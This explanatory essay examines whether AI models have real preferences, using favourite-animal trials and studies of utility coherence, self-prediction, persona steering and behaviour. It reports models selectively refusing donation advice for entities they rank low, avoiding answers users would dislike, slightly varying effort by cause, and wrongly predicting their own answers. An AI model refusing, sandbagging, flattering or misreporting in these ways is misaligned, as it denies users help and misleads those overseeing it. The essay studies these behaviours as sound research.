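The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel asked ChatGPT 5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Grok 4 and Gemini 3 for their favourite animal ten times each, always in a new chat. They named the octopus in 37 of 40 trials and the dolphin in the other three, all from Gemini. Some replies began with a disclaimer about not really having favourites, and Gemini twice named an animal only after the follow-up "If you had to choose?"

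He then opened three more chats with each model and first asked for its second favourite animal. The models chose the octopus again in 11 of 12 trials. When he next asked for their favourite, most named crows, ravens or the crow family.

| Favourite animal | Favourite asked first | Second favourite asked first |
|---|---|---|
| Octopus | 37 of 40 | 2 of 12 |
| Crow, raven or crow family | 0 of 40 | 8 of 12 |
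| Another animal | 3 of 40 | 2 of 12 |

In the ten of twelve chats where the model had ranked the octopus second, Schwitzgebel asked whether it would have chosen the octopus if he had first asked for its favourite. Every answer was no or probably not. He also asked how often the model would name the octopus as its favourite. Grok and ChatGPT estimated at or near 0%, and Claude's estimates ranged from 2 to 25%. In the first set of chats, all three had named it every time. ChatGPT and Grok made the same mistake about ice cream, where they usually answered mint chocolate chip whether asked for their favourite or their second favourite.

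The models name the same animal first, the octopus, almost regardless of whether the question asks for a favourite or a second favourite, and the next question then needs a different animal. If the second-favourite question had only ruled out the octopus, the models should have turned to the runner-up from the bare question. The only runner-up there was the dolphin, which no model named in the second set. This is thin evidence, because three of the four models had no runner-up in ten trials, but it suggests that the models named the crow because of the conversation.

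The octopus is also a weaker favourite in a broader sample. Schwitzgebel reports that Sean Harrington tested 22 models and found octopus at 37%, dolphin at 24% and dog at 12%, while crow was not among the common answers. Schwitzgebel doesn't know why his own results were so much more uniform. He mentions several possible reasons, including the choice of models, the exact prompt, model updates and the services' use of information about him.

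Why did the models then insist on the crow? Armstrong (2026), in *Written Once, Read Differently*, describes a possible mechanism. He gave 22 open models pairs of yes-or-no questions on the same subject, such as whether chess is a sport and whether chess is physically demanding. He inserted the first answer himself, as if the model had given it, and measured

coupling = log-odds of "yes" to question 2 after a "yes" to question 1 − the same log-odds after a "no"

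Changing that one word shifted the second answer, although nothing in the prompt asked for consistency. In every model, removing a single direction from the activations reduced the shift to at most 17% of its original size. Nobody has tested whether the same thing happens with favourite animals in commercial models. If it does, Schwitzgebel's follow-up questions measured the influence of the earlier answer as well as self-knowledge, and it would be better to ask for the prediction in a new chat.

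### Four tests

If someone prefers tea to coffee, we expect her to say so however we phrase the question. If she also prefers coffee to cocoa, she should choose tea over cocoa. She should be able to predict what she would order, and she should order tea when the choice is hers. These expectations give four tests for a model: stability under irrelevant rewording, coherence across choices, accurate self-prediction, and behaviour that matches stated preferences.

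People fail all four tests to some degree, so a single failure doesn't prove that a preference is absent. The tests are also partly independent, so a model could rank options coherently and still be unable to predict its own answers.

### Stability under rewording

The favourites in the one-word census hardly changed over three months, but the prompts stayed the same. Models' answers are much less stable when only the format of a question changes. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, gave five models 180 questions from international opinion surveys. They reversed the order of the answer options, or asked for the number of an option instead of its text. On a scale from 0 to 1, these changes often moved the average answer by more than 0.114, which is one standard deviation of the differences between countries in the human data. The models ran at temperature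 zero, so random sampling explains little of this.

The same researchers had the models compare cover letters that expressed different cultural values. Asking for a reason before the rating shifted the average rating by 0.77, on a scale from −1 to 1, when the letters differed in having a long-term or short-term outlook. It had no significant effect when they differed in their attitude to authority. Researchers therefore have to test separately for each subject whether a model's answers are stable.

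Röttger and colleagues had already raised similar doubts in *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* in 2024, when researchers often gave models political questionnaires and reported the scores as the models' politics. According to Khan and colleagues' summary, small changes in phrasing moved the answers by more than the differences the questionnaires were supposed to detect. Röttger and colleagues also showed that answers to multiple-choice questions may not carry over to open conversation, a limitation that later studies of model preferences still mention.

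Some of the instability may be confined to close calls. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, report that a model's ordering of options stays fairly stable while the intensity of its preference does not, and that this becomes visible only near indifference. A standard choice model shows why. Let the probability of choosing A over B be

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−k × d))

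where d is how much better A is and k is the intensity. With d = 6, halving k from 1 to 0.5 lowers the probability from 99.8% to 95%, and few experiments would notice. With d = 1, the same change takes it from 73% to 62%. The census fits this pattern, since one of the two favourites that changed in three months was the gemstone, where diamond and sapphire were nearly level. The octopus doesn't fit it, because an answer given in 37 of 40 trials looks nothing like a close call.

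### Coherence across choices

The best-known evidence that models have coherent preferences comes from Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*. They wrote 500 short descriptions of possible events, such as "You receive a pet parrot", and asked 23 models which of two they would prefer. The models had to answer A or B, and each pair appeared in both orders. The researchers then fitted a utility to every outcome, a number that says how much the model favours it:

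P(x over y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) )

Here μ is an outcome's average utility, σ² is the variance of its utility, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If x's average utility is one unit higher than y's and both have a σ of 1, the model should choose x 76% of the time. If both have a σ of 0.3, it should choose x 99% of the time.

If one set of utilities predicts nearly all the choices, the choices are coherent. The fit improved with model size. Another check is to count cycles, in which a model chooses x over y, y over z, and z over x. Random choices would produce a cycle in a quarter of all triplets, but the largest models produced one in less than 1%.

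When the outcomes were numbers of lives saved in different countries, these utilities implied that GPT-4o would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. Khan and colleagues suspected that the question format was responsible, because it gave the model no way to call the options equal. They asked GPT-4o about every pair of 11 countries, using both a four-point scale that forced a preference and a five-point scale with a neutral midpoint. GPT-4o's answers again implied a hierarchy of countries on the four-point scale, but it chose "no preference" every time on the five-point scale.

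That result weakens the claim about the value of lives a great deal, but it doesn't show that the hierarchy was an artefact. A developer has good reason to train a model to say that all lives count equally, and Mazeika and colleagues had already noted that the same model might deny such a preference if asked outright. The forced choices could reflect a real tendency that the trained answer hides, or they could just as well reflect weak associations with country names that affect the model's choice only when it must pick one. Evidence that GPT-4o treats people from those countries differently would help to decide between these explanations, but neither experiment looked for it. Khan and colleagues tested only GPT-4o on this question.

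Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, repeated the coherence test on 20 models using more ordinary material: questions from Quora and professional tasks. More capable models again had fewer cycles, with a correlation of −0.67 on the Quora questions. Part of this trend came from position bias. Six of the 20 models favoured the first or the second option so strongly that they would have chosen it about 76% of the time when the options were otherwise evenly matched. Without those six, the correlation was −0.60, and the rank correlation was no longer statistically significant. For the professional tasks, the trend mostly disappeared without the models that had a strong position bias.

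Coherence also doesn't show what an ordering is based on. In *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?*, Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026) had five models rank possible recipients of donations, once through pairwise choices and once as a complete list. The two rankings agreed closely (correlations of 0.91 to 0.92). As a control, they asked the models to put the recipients in alphabetical order, which the models did almost perfectly. An alphabetical order has no cycles and fits a utility function, but it doesn't show that a model prefers recipients whose names come earlier in the alphabet.

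### Self-prediction

Schwitzgebel explains in a comment that he used a question of taste because a model can't predict its answer to one, such as its favourite animal, from facts about the world alone. It can predict its answer to a question about the capital of France that way, without any information about itself.

Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, tested self-prediction with medical decisions. Each model received a patient's data and could diagnose a disease, rule it out or defer the decision. It also separately estimated the probability of disease. The researchers used the estimates and decisions to infer the penalty each model seemed to assign to a false alarm, a missed case and a deferral.

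Suppose a false diagnosis costs 1, a missed disease costs 5 and deferring costs 0.5 (invented numbers), and the probability of disease is 20%. Diagnosing the disease has an expected cost of 0.8 × 1 = 0.8, ruling it out has an expected cost of 0.2 × 5 = 1.0, and deferring costs 0.5, so the model should defer. If deferring cost 2, the model should diagnose. The researchers then asked the models to state their own costs and compared how many decisions each set of costs explained.

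| Model | Decisions matching its stated costs | Decisions matching costs inferred from its choices |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 24% | 82% |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 58% | 75% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 55% | 61% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 41% | 73% |

The second column has an advantage because the researchers fitted those costs to the same decisions they were meant to explain. Some models also deferred almost every time, which is easy to fit. Even so, the figures in the first column are low. Picking at random among the three possible actions would match about a third of the decisions, and GPT-5 with minimal reasoning did worse than that.

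In the same study, the model deferred less when the prompt repeated its own probability estimate, and its implied costs changed substantially. Repeating the estimate added no information, since the model had already worked it out from the same data. The model therefore does not seem to have had settled priorities.

Occasionally a model describes its own answer well. In an exchange that John Baez posted under Schwitzgebel's article, Claude Opus 4.5 ranked crows first and octopuses second, then said it had constructed the ranking during the conversation rather than retrieved it from a stable structure. This description fits Schwitzgebel's data better than any of the replies he collected. But Claude may have been drawing more on what it has learned to say about language models than on any access to its own workings.

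### Links to behaviour

Stated preferences can predict advice very well. Slama and colleagues, at the UK AI Security Institute, asked five leading models which of 72 entities they preferred. In separate conversations, a user asked the models which of two entities should receive a donation. The models tended to recommend the entities they had said they preferred, with correlations between 0.94 and 0.98. They also refused more often to advise on donations to entities they ranked low, with correlations between 0.57 and 0.83.

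The advice result is weaker evidence of a preference than the correlations suggest. "Which do you prefer?" and "Which should I give to?" are nearly the same question, so a high correlation may mostly show that the ranking stays similar when the question is reworded. The refusals are better evidence, because the models refused selectively without being prompted to.

In a harder test, the researchers checked whether models try less hard for causes they rank low. The user claimed to be in a competition where each correct answer earned money for a named entity, and the models answered 9,427 reading questions. Two models were slightly more accurate for entities they preferred, one showed the opposite tendency, and two showed no clear relationship. In the model with the strongest relationship, accuracy ranged only from 88.9% to 89.5%. The researchers found no effect on longer tasks with software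 tools, but that experiment was too small to detect a weak one. They suggest that training to be helpful may override the preferences, or that the preferences are shallow associations that influence little beyond what the models say.

Wang and colleagues tested something closer to behaviour by making their 20 models do whatever they chose. In one experiment, the models chose between a shorter and a longer version of the same task. Some tasks were tedious, such as converting temperatures or sorting words, and others were creative, such as writing metaphors. The models chose the shorter version more often when the task was tedious, and this gap was larger in more capable models. Length alone can't explain the difference, because the researchers compared tasks that needed about the same amount of text.

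In another experiment, the models chose which of two questions to answer. Nearly every model liked one kind best, the "leisure" questions, which the researchers had written to elicit the sort of text that models produce when free to write anything. Models also avoided questions whose honest answer the user would probably not want to hear. The effect was 310 points on the Elo scale used for chess players, where

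P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−difference/400))

so a model would pick such a question only about 14% of the time over one that was otherwise similar. The labels came from the models themselves, which agreed only moderately on them, so the figure is rough.

The model has to do the work it chooses, so its choices are more than mere statements. But it chooses in the first line of its reply, and the authors have no evidence that sorting 160 words is a burden to it. They also cite Zhou and Ackerman (2026), who tried to motivate models with outcomes the models favoured and found no reliable improvement in their work. This gives some reason to doubt that the models prefer those outcomes, just as we would doubt a person who said she loved chocolate but would never do anything to get it.

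Anthropic has begun to report such choices in its system cards, the documents that accompany new models. The most recent cards that Wang and colleagues cite are from 2026, for Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos. They cover how harmful, helpful, difficult and urgent a task is, and how much agency it gives the model. Wang and colleagues mention no tests in these cards of whether rewording changes the results, and they object that the results cover only one family of models.

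### "Models don't have preferences"

Waldek Mastykarz, who works with developers at Microsoft, thinks it is misguided to look for preferences in models. In *Models don’t have preferences, they have context* (2026), he responds to the many people who have asked chatbots which web framework to use and concluded that Claude prefers React. He writes that the answer in an empty chat will probably be React, because React dominates the training text, but that in a project full of files for Svelte, a rival framework, the answer will be Svelte. He compares asking in an empty chat to asking someone for their favourite restaurant in a city they have never visited, since they may name one without revealing anything about their taste.

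Much of the evidence in earlier sections supports him. Chatbots favoured a policy described as already in place but opposed the same policy when it was described as new, and the octopus lost first place when another question was asked beforehand. Someone who saw only one version of either prompt might have taken the answer for a settled opinion.

But the answer must also depend on the model, because models respond differently to the same context. When users argued for opposite sides of a topic, Llama 4 Maverick usually agreed with both and Claude Haiku 4.5 rarely did. Mastykarz also describes the answer a model gives in an empty chat as noise, which is hard to reconcile with his own explanation of it. Noise would not produce React again and again. The Svelte example doesn't show that a preference has disappeared either, since a programmer who loves React would also recommend Svelte for a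 Svelte project.

These objections don't undermine his practical advice that a company should test a model on Svelte code if it wants to know whether the model writes Svelte well.

### Preferences as dispositions

Wang and colleagues use "preference" for a stable disposition to choose one thing over another, which leaves open whether a model feels anything. People use the word in much the same way for animals. An owner can find out that a cat prefers fish to chicken by putting out two bowls, without knowing what the cat feels. A disposition may also show only under certain conditions. Sugar is soluble even while it is dry, and a model may be disposed to recommend React even while it is recommending Svelte to someone who needs it.

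The definition makes preferences measurable, and the measurements predict some of what models do. Models recommend donating to entities they rank highly, and models that avoid long, tedious tasks avoid several kinds of them. Wang and colleagues add that some of these tendencies, such as avoiding tedious tasks, seem contrary to what developers would want, so these are unlikely to be instructions the models are just following.

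The definition is too broad, because it would count a loaded die's stable disposition to land on six as a preference. Models name the oak almost as reliably, but hardly anyone would infer that they prefer oaks. The natural fix is to require that the disposition be tied to the option itself and not just to a particular wording. The model should still favour the option when it is listed second, when the question asks for a ranking, and when choosing it means having to do work.

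The octopus answer doesn't meet that requirement. The models strongly tend to mention the octopus early when asked about animals they like, but they don't reliably place it above other animals. The aversion to tedious tasks meets the requirement better, since it appeared with three different tasks and at several lengths. So a model might have some preferences in this sense while many of its best-known favourites don't qualify.

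### Preferences of a persona or a conversation

Preferences may belong to individual conversations rather than to the model. Schwitzgebel discusses a suggestion by the philosopher David Chalmers that the "you" in a chat is best understood as the conversation thread. On this view, the question about a second favourite creates a conversation partner who likes crows best and octopuses second best, while a different thread has a different partner, who likes octopuses best. Neither partner changes its mind, so there is no instability to explain.

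A related view, which builds on the persona selection model and has some experimental support, assigns preferences to the persona, the character the model is playing. In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) had two open models choose between thousands of pairs of tasks, fitted utilities to the choices, and found a direction in the activations that predicted those utilities. Earlier work had found traces of which side a model takes on contested questions, and this direction seems to represent a more general evaluation. In Gemma 3 27B, shifting the activations for one task's words along the direction and those for the other task's words against it moved the chance of choosing the first task from about 1% to 99%.

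Next, they told Gemma to play an evil character. As the default assistant, Gemma had scored harmful tasks well below harmless ones along this direction (a difference of −4.52). As the evil character, it scored harmful tasks higher than harmless ones (+1.15). A separate program that only encoded the text of the same conversations showed no reversal, which makes it less likely that the direction only tracks the topic.

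The direction found with the assistant also worked for other characters. It predicted the evil character's choices weakly but with the right sign (a correlation of 0.24), even though that character's utilities were slightly negatively correlated with the assistant's (−0.15). Pushing along the same direction controlled the choices of all six other personas. Gilg and colleagues found no sign of an underlying set of preferences shared by all the personas. The personas seem to partly share a mechanism for evaluating things, with each persona determining what that mechanism evaluates as good.

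Schwitzgebel replies to the thread view that the answer to his follow-up was wrong whether or not the conversation partner existed before the first question. If the partner didn't exist yet, an accurate answer would have been that another partner would have replied to the other question and would have liked octopuses best. If it did exist, it would have said "octopus" had he asked for its favourite first, so its denial was false.

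This rules out using the thread view to excuse the false predictions. A thread might still have preferences, since people have preferences even when they are wrong about what they would have said in other circumstances. A more serious problem is that if every chat has a new subject, answers in different chats are by definition never inconsistent, so no comparison of chats could count against anyone's preference. The thread view also doesn't explain why 37 of 40 supposedly separate partners liked the same animal. Explaining that requires looking at the models and their training. The persona view works better, because one assistant persona appears in many chats and its answers can conflict.

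### Agreement between models as evidence

Models often agree on what they favour. Mazeika and colleagues found that the utilities of different models became more similar as the models became more capable. The 20 models that Wang and colleagues tested ranked the ten kinds of question in much the same order, with a median correlation of 0.79 between pairs of models. Some people argue that this is more than a shared habit, because if systems built by rival companies all reason about what matters and reach the same conclusion, the reasoning may be sound, just as a finding is more credible when separate laboratories get the same result.

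The strength of that argument depends on whether the models' errors are independent. Suppose ten models each have a 60% chance (an invented figure) of answering a yes-or-no question correctly, and you had no view beforehand. If their errors are independent and all ten say yes, the odds in favour of yes are (0.6/0.4)¹⁰, or about 58 to 1. If all ten learned the answer from the same source, their answers count as only one piece of evidence, and the odds are 1.5 to 1.

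Most cases lie in between. A standard formula gives the number of independent witnesses that n equally correlated ones are worth:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

where ρ is the correlation between any two models' errors. With 105 models, as in the census, a correlation of 0.1 leaves about nine independent witnesses, and a correlation of 0.5 leaves two. Adding models doesn't help much, because the effective number can never exceed 1/ρ.

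Nobody knows ρ for questions about what matters, but there are good reasons to think it is high. Mazeika and colleagues suggest that the convergence they found comes from overlapping training text. Training on other models' replies, or on ratings that favour conventional answers, would make the models' errors even more similar.

Agreement grows with capability, which fits two explanations. Better reasoners may come closer to the truth, as defenders of the argument can claim, or better learners may come closer to whatever is common in their shared training text. The models' stated reasons don't show which explanation is right. Every model in Schwitzgebel's test cited the octopus's intelligence, which is just as good a reason to choose a dolphin or a crow.

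Models also agree less when they act than when they write. When Wang and colleagues let their models write about anything, 84% of the 400 essays had a contemplative tone, and memory and attention were the most common themes. When the models had free time and software tools instead, their activities varied. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro drew mathematical patterns, and GPT-5.4 read astronomy news. If independent reflection had led the models to one view of what is worthwhile, one might expect their activities to overlap more.

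Changing the premises would give better evidence of reasoning. If models say that suffering matters most because of some argument, their answer should change when a prompt removes a premise the argument depends on, and stay the same when it removes an irrelevant one. There is no reason to expect this pattern from a model that repeats a common opinion. An argument can also be assessed without counting how many models give it. Euclid's proof that there are infinitely many primes is convincing because anyone can check it, and it is no more convincing when ten models give it.

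### What a fair test would report

The faults in these experiments suggest what a better one would include. For the favourite animal, it might look like this:

| Requirement | Example | Mistake it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Several wordings | "Favourite animal", "the animal you like best", "the animal you find most appealing" | Taking a reaction to one phrase for a preference |
| Both orders | Favourite first and second favourite first; the octopus listed first and listed second | Taking the first answer to come up, or the first in a list, for the best-liked |
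| Each alternative named in turn | The same added sentence about an octopus, a dolphin, a dog and a crow | Crediting the octopus with an effect that any named animal would have |
| A baseline with nothing named | The bare question, in new chats | Having no default answer to measure changes against |
| A behavioural measure | A choice between two equally long writing tasks, one about octopuses and one about crows, which the model then has to do | Relying only on what the model says it likes |

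Reports should give the results separately for each version of the prompt. In Schwitzgebel's data, the octopus was the favourite in 93% of trials with one order and 17% with the other. The average, 55%, is far from both and could be mistaken for a mild preference. Giving the lowest share alongside the average would make the problem obvious.

Naming each animal in turn also gives a rough measure of how strong a preference is. In an invented example, if mentioning crows raised their share from 0 to 10% and left the octopus at 85%, the octopus would be a robust favourite. If mentioning crows raised their share to 70%, and mentioning dogs did the same for dogs, the models would mostly be repeating whichever animal the prompt mentioned.

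Two additions to the test would take little work. Researchers should run it both with and without a "no preference" option, since GPT-4o's ranking of countries disappeared when the model had that option. They should also ask the model to predict its own answers in a new chat, before it has given any answer that it might try to stay consistent with.

Twelve trials are also too few to estimate the share precisely. Octopus was the answer in eleven of them, which is compatible with a true share anywhere from about 62% to almost 100%, even if one ignores that the trials came from only four models. A few hundred short chats per model would narrow that range considerably and cost very little, given that Wang and colleagues ran their whole study of 20 models for about $800.
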